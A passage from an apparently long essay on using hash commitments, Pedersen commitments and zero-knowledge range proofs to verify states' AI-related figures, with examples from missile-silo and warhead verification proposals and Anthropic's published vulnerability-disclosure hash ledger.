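At that rate, a 90% chance of detection would take 920 demonstrations, or 460 years. Patton and Podvig acknowledge in a footnote that the probability is "rather small" but note that it isn't zero, whereas an honest list would have no duplicates.

Outsiders would be more likely to find a silo listed twice if the state kept the same list for years, because they could compare each newly opened line with all the earlier ones. After ten years and 40 openings, they would have roughly an 80% chance of having seen some silo on two different lines. However, the procedure lets the state make a new list whenever it wants, so that it can move missiles around. After that, finding a silo on a different line than before would not show that it had been listed twice.

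A better solution, suggested by the 2019 escrow, is for the state to commit to both the list of 200 lines and a tree with 300 leaves, one for each silo in the public order. An empty silo's leaf would contain the number of its line on the list, and any other silo's leaf would contain a blank. Every leaf would have its own salt. If the beacon selected line 138, the state would open that line, revealing Silo D-96, and then open that silo's leaf, which would have to contain 138.

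Each silo has one leaf, which has room for only one line number, so a silo entered on lines 17 and 138 would fail the check on one of them. A state with 50 duplicates would have 50 lines that fail. Opening two lines would have a 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% chance of exposing at least one of them, compared with 0.25% before, and eight demonstrations would have a 99% chance. A state that used loaded silos instead of duplicates would still face the 25% chance each time. The leaves of the loaded silos would stay sealed throughout.

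A single tree in which each leaf recorded either "empty" or "loaded" would also rule out duplicates, but about a third of random draws from it would reveal a missile's location. To avoid that, the state would have to prove how many leaves record "empty" without opening them, which requires the kind of cryptographic proof covered in the next section.

### From silos to AI figures

Some of this would work for AI with few changes. Country A could give each of its data centres a leaf that records the number of chips in the building. A beacon could choose which leaves Country A had to open, and inspectors could visit those buildings and count the chips. As in the North Korean design, the outer message might give only a building's location and purpose, while an inner message gives the types and numbers of chips. Challenges would work too, at least for large data centres, whose cooling equipment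 and power lines are visible from above. If satellites found a building that looked like a large data centre, outsiders could ask Country A to prove whether it was in the tree.

Random checks would be much less effective for the five national totals. They work well against missile cheating because a few extra missiles make little difference, so a state has to falsify many entries to gain much, whereas Country A might need to falsify only one figure. If officials had lied about a single quarter's incidents, a random sample of eight opened figures from the 40 in two years of records would include the false one only 20% of the time.

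Even then, somebody would have to recognize it as false. Satellites can photograph a silo, which either holds a missile or doesn't. But if Country A opens its record in 2029 and reveals that a model scored 67% on a hacking evaluation in 2027, inspectors will have no site to visit. They could repeat the evaluation only if Country A had kept the model and the exact test conditions, and could show that this was the model it had tested in 2027. The chip count also becomes harder to check over time. UNIDIR's state shows its silos on the day that its list describes, whereas by 2029 Country A may have moved or scrapped many of the chips it counted in 2027.

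## What can be proved about the figures without revealing them?

Every check described so far ends with the state opening an entry, but outsiders could often accept less information. A rival worried about enormous training runs mainly wants to know that none of them exceeded an agreed ceiling, and Country A may be willing to show that even if it would never reveal the number of operations. Ordinary digests can't prove that a figure is below a ceiling without revealing the figure, so Country A needs other cryptographic tools.

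### What outsiders can learn from digests alone

An outsider who holds eight quarterly statements and no openings can check when each one appeared and whether it has the right format, a valid signature, a valid beacon value and the digest of the previous statement. The digests don't show which of two quarters had more chips, whether incidents are rising or how many chips two data centres have in total.

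If the figures are to stay secret, outsiders must not be able to tell from two commitments alone which holds the larger number. Otherwise, a rival could commit to 500,000 chips, compare that commitment with Country A's, then try 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the result, and find the exact count after about 20 comparisons. A safe comparison therefore has to require something that only Country A knows, such as the salt. Addition is less dangerous, because the sum of two hidden numbers can also stay hidden.

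### Commitments that add up

Pedersen commitments, the elliptic-curve kind mentioned earlier, allow such sums. Each has the form C = *r*G + *s*H, where *r* is the figure, *s* is a secret random number, and G and H are public points (so H is not the hash function here). Adding two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the figures:

(*r*₁G + *s*₁H) + (*r*₂G + *s*₂H) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂)G + (*s*₁ + *s*₂)H.

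Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points to show the arithmetic. Let G be 7 and H be 45, and after each calculation keep only the remainder from dividing by 1,009. Suppose that Country A's 412,000 chips are in three data centres:

| Data centre | Chips (thousands) | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 320 | 315 |
| South | 200 | 871 | 235 |
| West | 62 | 508 | 87 |
| Total | 412 | 690 | 637 |

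The first commitment, for example, is the remainder of 150 × 7 + 320 × 45. An outsider who sees only the last column can add the three commitments and get 637. Country A then reveals the total, 412, and the combined random number, 690. The outsider checks that 412 × 7 + 690 × 45 also leaves a remainder of 637, and learns nothing more about the individual sites.

With numbers this simple, Country A could cheat by claiming a total of 400 with the random number 221, which also gives 637. Anyone can find that pair by division. To cheat on a real curve, Country A would need the number *x* for which H = *x*G. Pedersen commitments are binding only as long as finding *x* (the discrete logarithm problem) is infeasible, an assumption that hash commitments don't need. A large quantum computer could find *x*, and an ordinary computer may now be enough for some curves. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found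 Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the flaw the two companies found doesn't require a quantum computer.

Country A could also cheat, whatever the curve, by inventing a fourth data centre with −100,000 chips, which would lower the total to 312,000. *SoK: Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trick in digital payments, where someone who can commit to a negative amount can create coins from nothing. Each commitment therefore needs a proof that the number inside isn't negative.

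### How a proof can reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement about hidden data is true and tells them nothing else about the data. A simple example is a proof that Country A had the same number of serious incidents in two quarters. Let C₂ and C₃ be Pedersen commitments to the two numbers. If the numbers are equal, the G parts cancel out when an outsider subtracts one commitment from the other:

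C₃ − C₂ = *d*H, where *d* = *s*₃ − *s*₂.

Country A only has to show that it knows *d*:

1. Country A picks a random number *k* and publishes K = *k*H.
2. The outsider replies with a random number *c*.
3. Country A publishes *z* = *k* + *cd*.
4. The outsider checks that *z*H = K + *c*(C₃ − C₂).

If the incident counts differed, a multiple of G would be left over, and Country A could answer at most one value of *c* correctly. It would have to guess that value before publishing K.

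The answer *z* doesn't reveal *d*, because the random *k* masks it. An outsider who doesn't know *d* could write a perfect imitation of the whole exchange by choosing *z* and *c* first and then working out the K that fits. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge when it can be imitated this way, because an exchange that anyone could have written can't contain a secret. The real exchange is convincing only because Country A had to publish K before it saw *c*.

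Country A can't hold this exchange with every reader of its statements, so it computes *c* as a hash of K and the two commitments, which makes *c* unpredictable until K is fixed. It then publishes K and *z*, and anyone can check them at any time.

### A ceiling on the largest training run

Now suppose that a treaty limits any training run to 5 × 10²⁶ operations and lets a country's largest run grow by at most half from one quarter to the next. Country A commits to its figures in units of 10²⁴ operations. Its figure for the third quarter of 2027 is *r*₃ = 310, and for the second quarter it was *r*₂ = 240. It has to prove that

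500 − *r*₃ ≥ 0 and 3*r*₂ − 2*r*₃ ≥ 0.

The two results are 190 and 100, so both conditions hold. Outsiders can't see these numbers, but they can compute commitments to them, 500G − C₃ and 3C₂ − 2C₃, from what Country A has published. Country A then proves that neither committed number is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses the same method to show that a person wrote a text over a plausible length of time. It subtracts commitments to successive timestamps and proves that each gap lies between two limits.

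A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. The usual kind works with binary digits. In binary, 190 is 10111110, or 128 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2. Country A commits to each of the eight digits, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, multiplied by 128, 64, 32 and so on, add up to the number in the original commitment. To show that a digit *b* is 0 or 1, it can commit to another number *a* and prove that *ab* = 0 and *a* + *b* = 1. A negative number would fail because arithmetic on the curve wraps around, turning −5 into a number with more than 70 decimal digits, which is far too large to write in eight binary digits.

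Separate commitments to every digit take up a lot of space. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) merges all the checks into one equation about two lists of numbers, then repeatedly replaces the lists with lists half as long, so doubling the number of binary digits adds only 64 bytes to the proof. A Bulletproof for a 64-digit range takes 672 bytes in one common implementation, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), and a later version reduces that to 576. Country A also has to prove that *r*₃ isn't negative, but a single Bulletproof covering all three conditions would need only about 800 bytes.

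Some range proofs need only a hash function. To commit to an age of 30, an official hashes a random value 30 times and publishes the result. The holder can prove an age of at least 18 by revealing the value after 12 hashes, which a checker hashes 18 more times to match the published result. Christ and colleagues found a refined version of this to be among the fastest schemes they tested, but it is safe only if someone trustworthy makes the commitment. Country A would make its own commitment, and because every value in the series is also the start of a shorter series, it could later open a commitment to 30 as a commitment to 29 or any smaller number.

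### Proofs about hashed records

Country A's records consist of salted hashes, and it can prove statements about those without using Pedersen commitments at all. General-purpose proof systems accept almost any statement that a program can check. For the training run, Country A would prove that it knows two entries, with their salts and paths, for which all of the following hold:

1. The paths lead from the entries to the roots that Country A published for the second and third quarters of 2027.
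2. Both entries have the agreed format and name the right quarter.
3. The number of operations in the later entry is at most 5 × 10²⁶.
4. Twice that number is at most three times the number in the earlier entry.

The roots and limits are public, and everything else stays secret. Software translates the statement into a long list of simple equations, called constraints, and Country A proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all.

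Google has built something close to this for phones. *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) describes a system in which a US state signs a digital driving licence that contains salted SHA-256 digests of the holder's details. The phone can then prove that the signature is valid and that one of the digests contains "over 18", without showing the licence. For a licence of 2,231 bytes, the phone took 1.2 seconds to make the proof, and checking it took 0.6 seconds. A catalogue entry, *Longfellow*, gives the proof's size as about 300 kilobytes. Google released the code with *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, which suggested that EU countries build it into their digital identity wallets.

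Country A's proof should be no harder to make. It has to hash about 20 blocks of 64 bytes, while the licence alone fills 35. It also needn't prove anything about signatures, since those on its quarterly statements are public. Country A can decide later what to prove. If a treaty in 2029 sets a limit that nobody had thought of in 2027, Country A can show whether its old records met it, provided it still has the salts.

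A proof covers only what its constraints require, so mistakes in them are a risk. If a programmer forgot to include a check on which quarter each entry names, Country A could prove its case with figures from a quieter quarter. *SoK: What Don't We Know?*, by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, studies security flaws in real proof systems and objects to the common view that such proofs are "just math". Outsiders should therefore inspect the program that generates the constraints before they rely on any proof.

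### Sizes, setups and quantum computers

Some of the smallest proofs depend on a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers before any proof can be made. Anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements. Groth16, a widely used system, needs a new setup for each kind of statement. PLONK needs one setup for all statements up to a certain size, and Bulletproofs need none. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) compares the three on a small statement about the location of a photograph. The proof was 256 bytes with Groth16, 768 bytes with PLONK, and 1,056 bytes with Bulletproofs, which took about 1.5 seconds to check. Several parties can share a setup so that nobody learns all the secret numbers, so if Country A used Groth16, its rivals should take part in the setup.

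All three systems use elliptic curves, so a state with a large quantum computer could forge their proofs. Systems that rely only on hash functions should resist this attack, but their proofs are much larger. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration*, recently made a hash-based proof that fits into a single Ethereum transaction. If someone uses a quantum computer to steal an account's key, the owner can still prove that the account comes from a secret seed that the thief doesn't have. The proof is about 190 kilobytes, whereas an earlier proof of a simpler statement was 5.4 megabytes.

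The table compares these systems, with the figures for range proofs taken from Christ and colleagues:

| Proof | Size | Time to make | Time to check | Trusted setup | Survives a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, 64-digit range | About 670 bytes | 12 ms | 2.5 ms | No | No |
| Groth16, 64-digit range | 192 bytes | 34 ms | 4 ms | Yes | No |
| Best lattice-based proof, 32-digit range | 5.9 KB | Not given | Not given | No | Probably |
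| Frigo and shelat, entry in a signed licence | 300 KB | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | No | Probably |
| Jin and colleagues, Ethereum account | 190 KB | 111 s | 38 ms | No | Probably |

A quantum computer could still forge the elliptic-curve signatures on Google's licences. Jin and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that their proof reveals nothing to an attacker with a quantum computer.

For a state that publishes four statements a year, 300 kilobytes is trivial, so Country A should use a hash-based system. Pedersen commitments are worth the extra assumption mainly when many sites or companies publish their own commitments and outsiders want to add them up without anyone's help. Even with Pedersen commitments, a future quantum computer wouldn't reveal the figures, and a reliably dated proof, like a reliably dated signature, would remain good evidence if nobody could have forged it at the time.

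### Passports for warheads

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine many of these tools in a working prototype. New START limited warheads indirectly, by attributing a number to each missile or bomber, and it left out shorter-range weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 warheads for those weapons, which are small and easy to move, so satellites can't track them. Perry and Zhukov propose giving every warhead a "passport", a confidential history that gains a line whenever the warhead's owner moves, repairs or dismantles it.

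For each new line, the owner does the following:

1. Fill in eleven fields, including the time, the place, the operation, the people involved, the serial numbers of key components and the digest of the warhead's previous line.
2. Commit to the fields with a salted Merkle tree.
3. Make a Groth16 proof that the new line follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules.
4. Send the commitment and the proof to the other side, which checks the proof immediately and stores the commitment.

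The digest of the previous line is itself a hidden field, so the other side receives a stream of commitments without knowing which belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are. The owner computes all the salts from one secret key. This saves storage, but a thief with the key could start guessing the contents of every field.

Perry and Zhukov wrote sample rules with retired officials who knew the two countries' warhead databases. Each line must have a later time than the line before it. Places and operations must come from agreed lists. On the American side, a transfer of custody must name two different people, and moving a warhead to a missile at Minot in North Dakota must take between 1 and 360 minutes.

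An owner sometimes breaks a rule for innocent reasons. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a Russian train has 72 to 80 hours to carry a warhead across the country, and a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia can't prove that the new line obeys the rules, so it marks the line as an exception, proves that it has done so and reveals its written explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

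The commitments use both the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94 hash functions, but the proofs rely on Groth16 alone. Groth16 depends on an elliptic curve and a trusted setup, so a state that secretly broke the curve could falsely prove that a forbidden move was allowed, however strong the hash functions were.

At agreed intervals, each side can challenge some of the other's commitments and ask to see particular fields. Suppose Russia challenges one commitment and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. If the United States also reveals the link to the previous line, Russia can deduce from the rules that the earlier line gave the same place and listed the warhead as inactive. Opening a field can therefore reveal parts of lines that are still sealed, so a state negotiating such rules should work out in advance what the other side could deduce from each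 opening.

On a cloud computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, the prototype took about 37 minutes to prove each update, including preparation. The proof was 384 bytes long, and the other side could check it in 23 milliseconds. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 updates a day would produce only 22.3 gigabytes of data to store over 30 years. Proving that many updates, however, would keep about 260 such computers busy all the time. Proving is slow mainly because of the hashing, since SHA-256 was not designed for use in proofs. Proving that one entry belongs to a tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256, compared with about 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs. But Poseidon is much newer, and cryptographers have studied it less.

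The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the project began, demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Its data would come from each country's own warhead database. Perry and Zhukov think both countries keep these databases accurate, because a wrong entry could mean a lost weapon. They also think a second, fake database might contradict satellite observations.

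Their proofs cover one update at a time and keep the number of warheads hidden, so they don't show that a country has fewer warheads than a treaty allows. To prove a cap, a state would have to commit to its whole list at once. For example, for each of the 300 missile silos in UNIDIR's proposal, the state could make a Pedersen commitment to 1 if the silo is loaded and 0 if it is empty. Outsiders could combine these into a commitment to the total, and the state would prove that the total is at most 100 and that each individual value is 0 or 1.

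A beacon could then draw a number from 1 to 200, say 30, and the state would have to show the 30th empty silo in the public order. Suppose this is silo 47. The state would open that silo's commitment and the sum of the 46 before it, which must be 17, because 29 of those silos are empty. No silo can appear twice, and the state never has to show a loaded one. But outsiders would learn that 17 of the first 46 silos are loaded, and each further demonstration would narrow down where the missiles are.

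### What a valid proof gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but a series of such statements can reveal the figure itself. If outsiders can choose a new limit after each answer, they can ask whether Country A's figure is in the lower half of its possible range, then keep halving the range until one value is left. Country A's record rounds its figures, so ten answers are enough to find the chip count, seven to find the hacking score, and 39 to find all five figures.

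Proofs can also reveal more when someone combines them with an opened figure. Suppose Country A has proved every quarter that its largest training run grew by no more than half. If it then opens the figure for the third quarter of 2027, 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, outsiders can work out that the second quarter's figure was at least 2.07 × 10²⁶ and the fourth quarter's at most 4.65 × 10²⁶, even though both are still sealed.

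A refusal is often as informative as an answer. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that Country A has passed the ceiling. If it has, it can't make the proof. If it hasn't, it might still decline 10% of the time, perhaps because officials fear setting a precedent. When Country A declines, the chance that it has passed the ceiling rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

Negotiations over the ceiling also reveal information, because a state is unlikely to accept a limit it expects to exceed within a year.

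Country A can limit these leaks by agreeing in advance on a short list of statements with round numbers as limits, and attaching the same proofs to every quarterly statement whether or not anyone asks. Outsiders then cannot move the limits closer to the real figures. If Country A exceeds the ceiling, it could follow Perry and Zhukov's rule for exceptions and publish an explanation in place of the proof. It could also prove that the run stayed below 6 × 10²⁶ operations. This would reassure outsiders that the breach was small, but would also reveal that the figure is between 5 and 6 × 10²⁶.

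## What does a matching hash prove, and what does it leave unproved?

Suppose Country A opens its record for the third quarter of 2027, and the digest, signature and date all check out. Outsiders have then learned some facts about the document, each of which depends on an assumption.

| What a correct opening shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| This exact record existed by October 12, 2027 | Someone whom Country A doesn't control kept a dated copy of the digest, and nobody can build a record to fit a digest that is already public |
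| Country A committed to it | Nobody else had the signing key or could forge the signature |
| Country A hasn't changed it since | Officials couldn't find two records with the same digest, and the format allows only one reading |

A matching hash can show that a record existed even if the hash function is too weak to show that the record never changed. If officials had prepared two records with the same hash (a collision) in 2027, they could later choose which one to reveal, but either would have existed in 2027.

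The signature covers the digests, not the figures. It shows that someone used Country A's key, but not that anyone senior read the record. A minister could truthfully say in 2029 that they had never seen the number of incidents, but the commitment would still bind Country A.

### What a valid opening leaves open

Nothing in the table above shows whether Country A really had 412,000 chips. Every check would still pass if officials misled outsiders in any of the following ways.

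| Not proved | Country A example | What might expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are true | Country A has 600,000 chips and enters 412,000 | Power use, chip sales, an inspection |
| Nothing is missing | The chip count leaves out one data centre inside a military base | A satellite picture of the building |
| The metric measures what its name suggests | The model scores 67% on the hacking evaluation, but most of the tasks resemble student exercises | Experts who can read the tasks |
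| No second set of books exists | The record gives four serious incidents, while the armed forces keep a private list of eleven | Someone who leaks the private list |
| Sealed records resemble opened ones | Country A opens a quarter with four incidents and never opens one with nine | A random draw that decides which quarters to open |

In the hacking example, officials haven't written any false numbers. The digest of the definitions stops them from redefining the evaluation later, but an unchanged definition can still be a poor one.

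Witnesses can expose a split view, but they can't catch a ministry that publishes one consistent chain to everybody while governing from a private list of incidents in another database.

### Opening only the good quarters

Selective opening lets Country A give a false impression with records that are all true. Suppose that it had the following numbers of serious incidents in its first eight quarters:

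3, 1, 4, 9, 0, 7, 2, 6.

Country A averages four serious incidents a quarter. In 2029 it reveals the figures for three quarters, which had one, zero and two incidents, and all three figures match their published hashes. An outsider who took these quarters as typical would think that Country A has about one serious incident a quarter.

The same three openings would be good evidence if a randomness beacon had chosen them instead of Country A. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight quarters, so the beacon would have had less than a 2% chance of picking the three best.

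Country A would have even more freedom if it could commit to ten different sets of figures for each quarter and open whichever looked best in 2029. Allowing only one numbered slot per quarter prevents this, because outsiders know that exactly one record belongs to the third quarter of 2027. A duty to open every record by a certain date would also stop Country A from choosing which quarters to reveal. Without that duty, outsiders can at least count the slots still sealed.

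What should they assume about those? In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed sellers who can prove how good their products are but may also stay silent. If buyers are suspicious enough, nearly every seller ends up speaking. Applied to Country A, the argument runs as follows:

1. The five sealed quarters have 3, 4, 9, 7 and 6 incidents, an average of 5.8. Suppose that outsiders guess this average and assume it of every sealed quarter.
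2. Country A then looks better if it opens the quarter with three incidents.
3. The average of the remaining four is 6.5, so it now pays to open the quarters with four and six.
4. That leaves seven and nine, with an average of eight. Country A opens the seven, and outsiders can conclude that the last sealed quarter was the worst.

Outsiders can treat a state's refusal to open a sealed record as a sign of a bad figure only if they know the record exists, opened records are true, and disclosure itself does the state no harm. A fixed schedule guarantees the first condition, but the other two are not guaranteed. A state may keep a respectable figure sealed because a rival would find it useful. The more good reasons a state has for secrecy, the less outsiders can infer from its refusal.

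### Refusals, lost salts and mismatches

A state that refuses to open one quarter after opening the others is more suspicious than a state that opens none, which may simply have a policy of secrecy. If Country A has opened seven quarters of incident counts, it can't easily argue that incident counts are too sensitive to reveal, so outsiders will look for something unusual about the eighth.

Outsiders can't distinguish a lost salt from a refusal to reveal it, and a state with something to hide will prefer to claim a loss. Suppose officials accidentally lose the salt in one quarter out of 200, a tenth of all quarters contain something embarrassing, and officials falsely report a loss in a fifth of those. They would then fake a loss in 2% of quarters and suffer a real one in 0.5%, so four out of five reported losses would be false. Keeping more copies of the salt makes real losses rarer, which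 makes any reported loss more suspicious. A treaty should therefore count a lost salt as a refusal.

A public mismatch is more likely to come from a careless official who used the wrong version of a file than from fraud. Officials can run the check privately before publishing, so a competent cheat would see the mismatch and claim to have lost the salt instead.

When a hash doesn't match, outsiders can often find out why. If Country A has revealed the true salt, they can test every possible record with it in seconds and see which one produces the published hash. Officials who changed four incidents to two but published the real salt would give away the original number. If no record matches, the salt is wrong or the original didn't follow the format, and Country A still hasn't opened its commitment.

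### Fifteen files from Anthropic

An AI company has already published commitments like these to a sceptical public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. They could describe very few because more than 99% still had no fix, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

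They therefore published 15 SHA-3 digests, each 224 bits long. Each digest is the hash of a document that either reports a flaw or demonstrates it. They promised to replace every digest with a link to its document once the software's owners had time to respond, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to them.

According to a footnote, the digests prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Anyone can check that none of them is literally empty, because the SHA-3-224 digest of an empty file is well known (it begins 6b4e0342) and isn't on the list. But a file of random characters would produce a digest that looks just like the others.

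Carlini and colleagues cite the wrong property, preimage resistance, to explain why they can't swap the files later. Anthropic wrote the documents itself, so binding depends on collision resistance, as it does for Country A. The mistake has no practical effect, because finding a collision in SHA-3-224 by brute force would take about 2¹¹² hashes. They also mention no salt, but that matters little because nobody could guess a long technical report word for word.

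As of July 17, 2026, the page still listed all 15 digests, so Anthropic had not yet replaced any of them with a document. That doesn't show that it had broken its promise, because the 135-day period starts only when it reports a flaw. Anthropic had found the flaws over roughly the month before the announcement, and if it had reported all of them by April 7, the last deadline would have been August 20. But the list doesn't give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't work out when any document is due. Country A should avoid this by publishing a date for each opening along with the commitment.

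### What the critics wanted instead

The critics mostly accepted that the files existed, but objected that people can learn little about a model from its successes alone. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, compares the published examples to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms, because other models that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in correct code. One reader of the essay suggested a rule like truth in advertising, under which anyone who releases only part of the information shares the blame for the wrong conclusions people draw from it.

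In *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about false alarms and said Anthropic hadn't compared the model with existing security tools. Khlaaf argued that withholding the model prevented experts from checking the claims independently.

Opening all 15 files would show that Anthropic had those documents in April, and software engineers could then check whether the flaws in them were real. It would not answer the objections above, because it would reveal nothing about the failed attempts, which Anthropic didn't commit to. To prove a success rate, a company would have to commit to the full list of attempts before it knew the results.

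### Seven thousand more

In May, Anthropic (2026) started a ledger of commitments separate from its original 15. By November 2 it had 7,349 entries, each with a 512-bit SHA-3 digest. The digest covers a structured file that includes a description of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a digest, even if it withdraws the finding, so anyone can count the withdrawals.

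The fixed file also preserves the original severity rating. If an outside security firm later changes its rating, the new one appears next to the old one. This is useful because the ratings do change. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published about five months after the April announcement, compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. A commitment can prove what Claude's ratings were, but the evidence that they were often too high had to come from the maintainers.

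Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also counted what had happened to the 2,736 entries then in the ledger:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicates | 2 |

The fixed entries, whose projects Garrity could identify, made up about 7% of the ledger. They are unlikely to be representative of the rest, because details come out sooner when a flaw is easy to repair. This biases the sample even if nobody at Anthropic is choosing which entries to reveal.

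Anthropic also selects which findings to hash. The ledger covers flaws that the company has reported or plans to report, and by November its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as valid, which partly supplies the false-alarm rate that critics had asked for in April. But the company's "true positive rate" includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of findings that were new and worth fixing.

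A hash can also match a total that is later corrected. In November Anthropic reported a lower total of flaws sent to maintainers than it had in October, and openly explained that it had discovered many were duplicates of its own findings. A hash of the October figure would still have matched, even though the figure was wrong.

The ledger's dates are also weak evidence. Anthropic says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the digest. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date of the earliest independent copy of the ledger that contains the entry. Garrity noticed that the dates on which findings were supposedly revealed didn't match when the public could first see the details, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk.

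Deadlines were also hard to judge. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted ten findings in June that had passed the company's 90-day limit without being opened and another 168 that would reach it within a month. But the policy allowed extensions and exceptions, so a late opening didn't necessarily violate it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for the more serious flaws reported from January 2027 and 45 days for others. It still lets the company adjust a deadline in "extenuating circumstances". That makes sense for dangerous software flaws, but if Country A had the same freedom, outsiders could learn little from a delay.

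### Why a false record is risky

Garrity could find these discrepancies because relevant evidence existed elsewhere, including with the maintainers and in public databases of software flaws. The case for a state committing to unverified figures depends on similar outside evidence emerging. A government that first announces its 2027 figures in 2029 can adjust them to fit everything that has leaked by then. If it committed to them in 2027, it had to choose any false figures without knowing what evidence would emerge later.

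Some of that evidence is physical. If an AI chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, then 412,000 chips need around 580 megawatts and 600,000 need 840. Country A would have to explain the 260-megawatt difference to anyone who had measured its data centres' power use. Chipmakers' sales figures and satellite pictures of new buildings would make the false count even harder to defend.

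The figures also have to fit one another. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Country A's largest training run would then occupy all 412,000 chips for

3.1 × 10²⁶ / (412,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.9 million seconds,

or about 22 days. If officials had entered a tenth of the chips and left the size of the run unchanged, it would have taken 218 days, which doesn't fit into a quarter. They could lower both numbers, but then they would have two lies to defend.

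People can contradict a record too. An official might defect with the private list of eleven incidents, or a new government might publish what its predecessor concealed. If someone leaks the sealed record itself, along with its salts, anyone can use the published hash to confirm that it is genuine, so Country A can't dismiss it as a forgery. The hash can't authenticate the private list, because Country A never committed to that list, so outsiders would have to judge it by other means.

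### When is the risk large enough?

This argument assumes a cheat who wants to avoid being caught. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell named this kind of cheat a covert adversary in their 2007 paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They had in mind businesses and governments, which may not be honest but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. A protocol in their model must catch cheating with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor and written ε, but doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It also must not accuse anyone who is honest.

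Whether a given ε is high enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a lie that nobody discovers and L the loss if somebody does. Lying is a bad bet when

εL > (1 − ε)G, or equivalently ε > G / (G + L).

If the loss from exposure is twice the gain from the lie, ε has to be above one third, but 10% is enough if the loss is nine times the gain.

To see how a commitment could tip the balance, suppose that damaging evidence has a 15% chance of coming out each year, that L is twice G, and that people stop looking in 2031. The expected gains below are in multiples of G.

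| What Country A does | Chance of exposure | Expected gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Announces false figures in 2029, with no earlier commitment | 28% | +0.17 |
| Commits in 2027 and must open in 2029 | 48% | −0.43 |
| Commits in 2027 and may refuse to open at no cost | 20% | +0.12 |

Without a commitment, only evidence that appears after 2029 can contradict Country A's figures, because officials will have adjusted them to fit anything earlier. A commitment with compulsory opening adds two years of risk, and lying is no longer worthwhile. But if Country A is free to refuse, it will wait until 2029 and open the record only if nothing has contradicted it. Lying is then nearly as attractive as it was without any commitment. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the duty to open the record, which the hash makes enforceable.

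The 15% is invented. No one knows the real number for any state, and it would vary a great deal between figures. Outsiders also can't assume that eight false quarters give them eight independent chances to catch the lie. If Country A hides one data centre for two years, a single photograph could expose every quarter, but if nobody takes that photograph, all eight false figures might go undetected. Aumann and Lindell's other requirement is also hard to meet, because defectors sometimes lie and satellite analysts sometimes miscount. An honest state could face a false accusation that it can't disprove without revealing more.

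### False assurance

The main objection is that a hash could make invented figures look trustworthy. A 64-character string looks scientific, and a newspaper might well report that Country A's figures had been "cryptographically verified". A government could also offer its hashes as a substitute for inspectors. Outsiders might then believe false figures that they would have doubted if the government had simply announced them.

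To see how much a matching hash should change outsiders' minds, imagine 100 governments that announce their 2027 figures in 2029. Fifty would tell the truth in any case, 20 would invent their figures from the start, and 30 would wait until 2029 and choose whatever figures suited them. Without commitments, outsiders who know this breakdown should give any announcement a 50% chance of being true, assuming that the 30 all announce something false.

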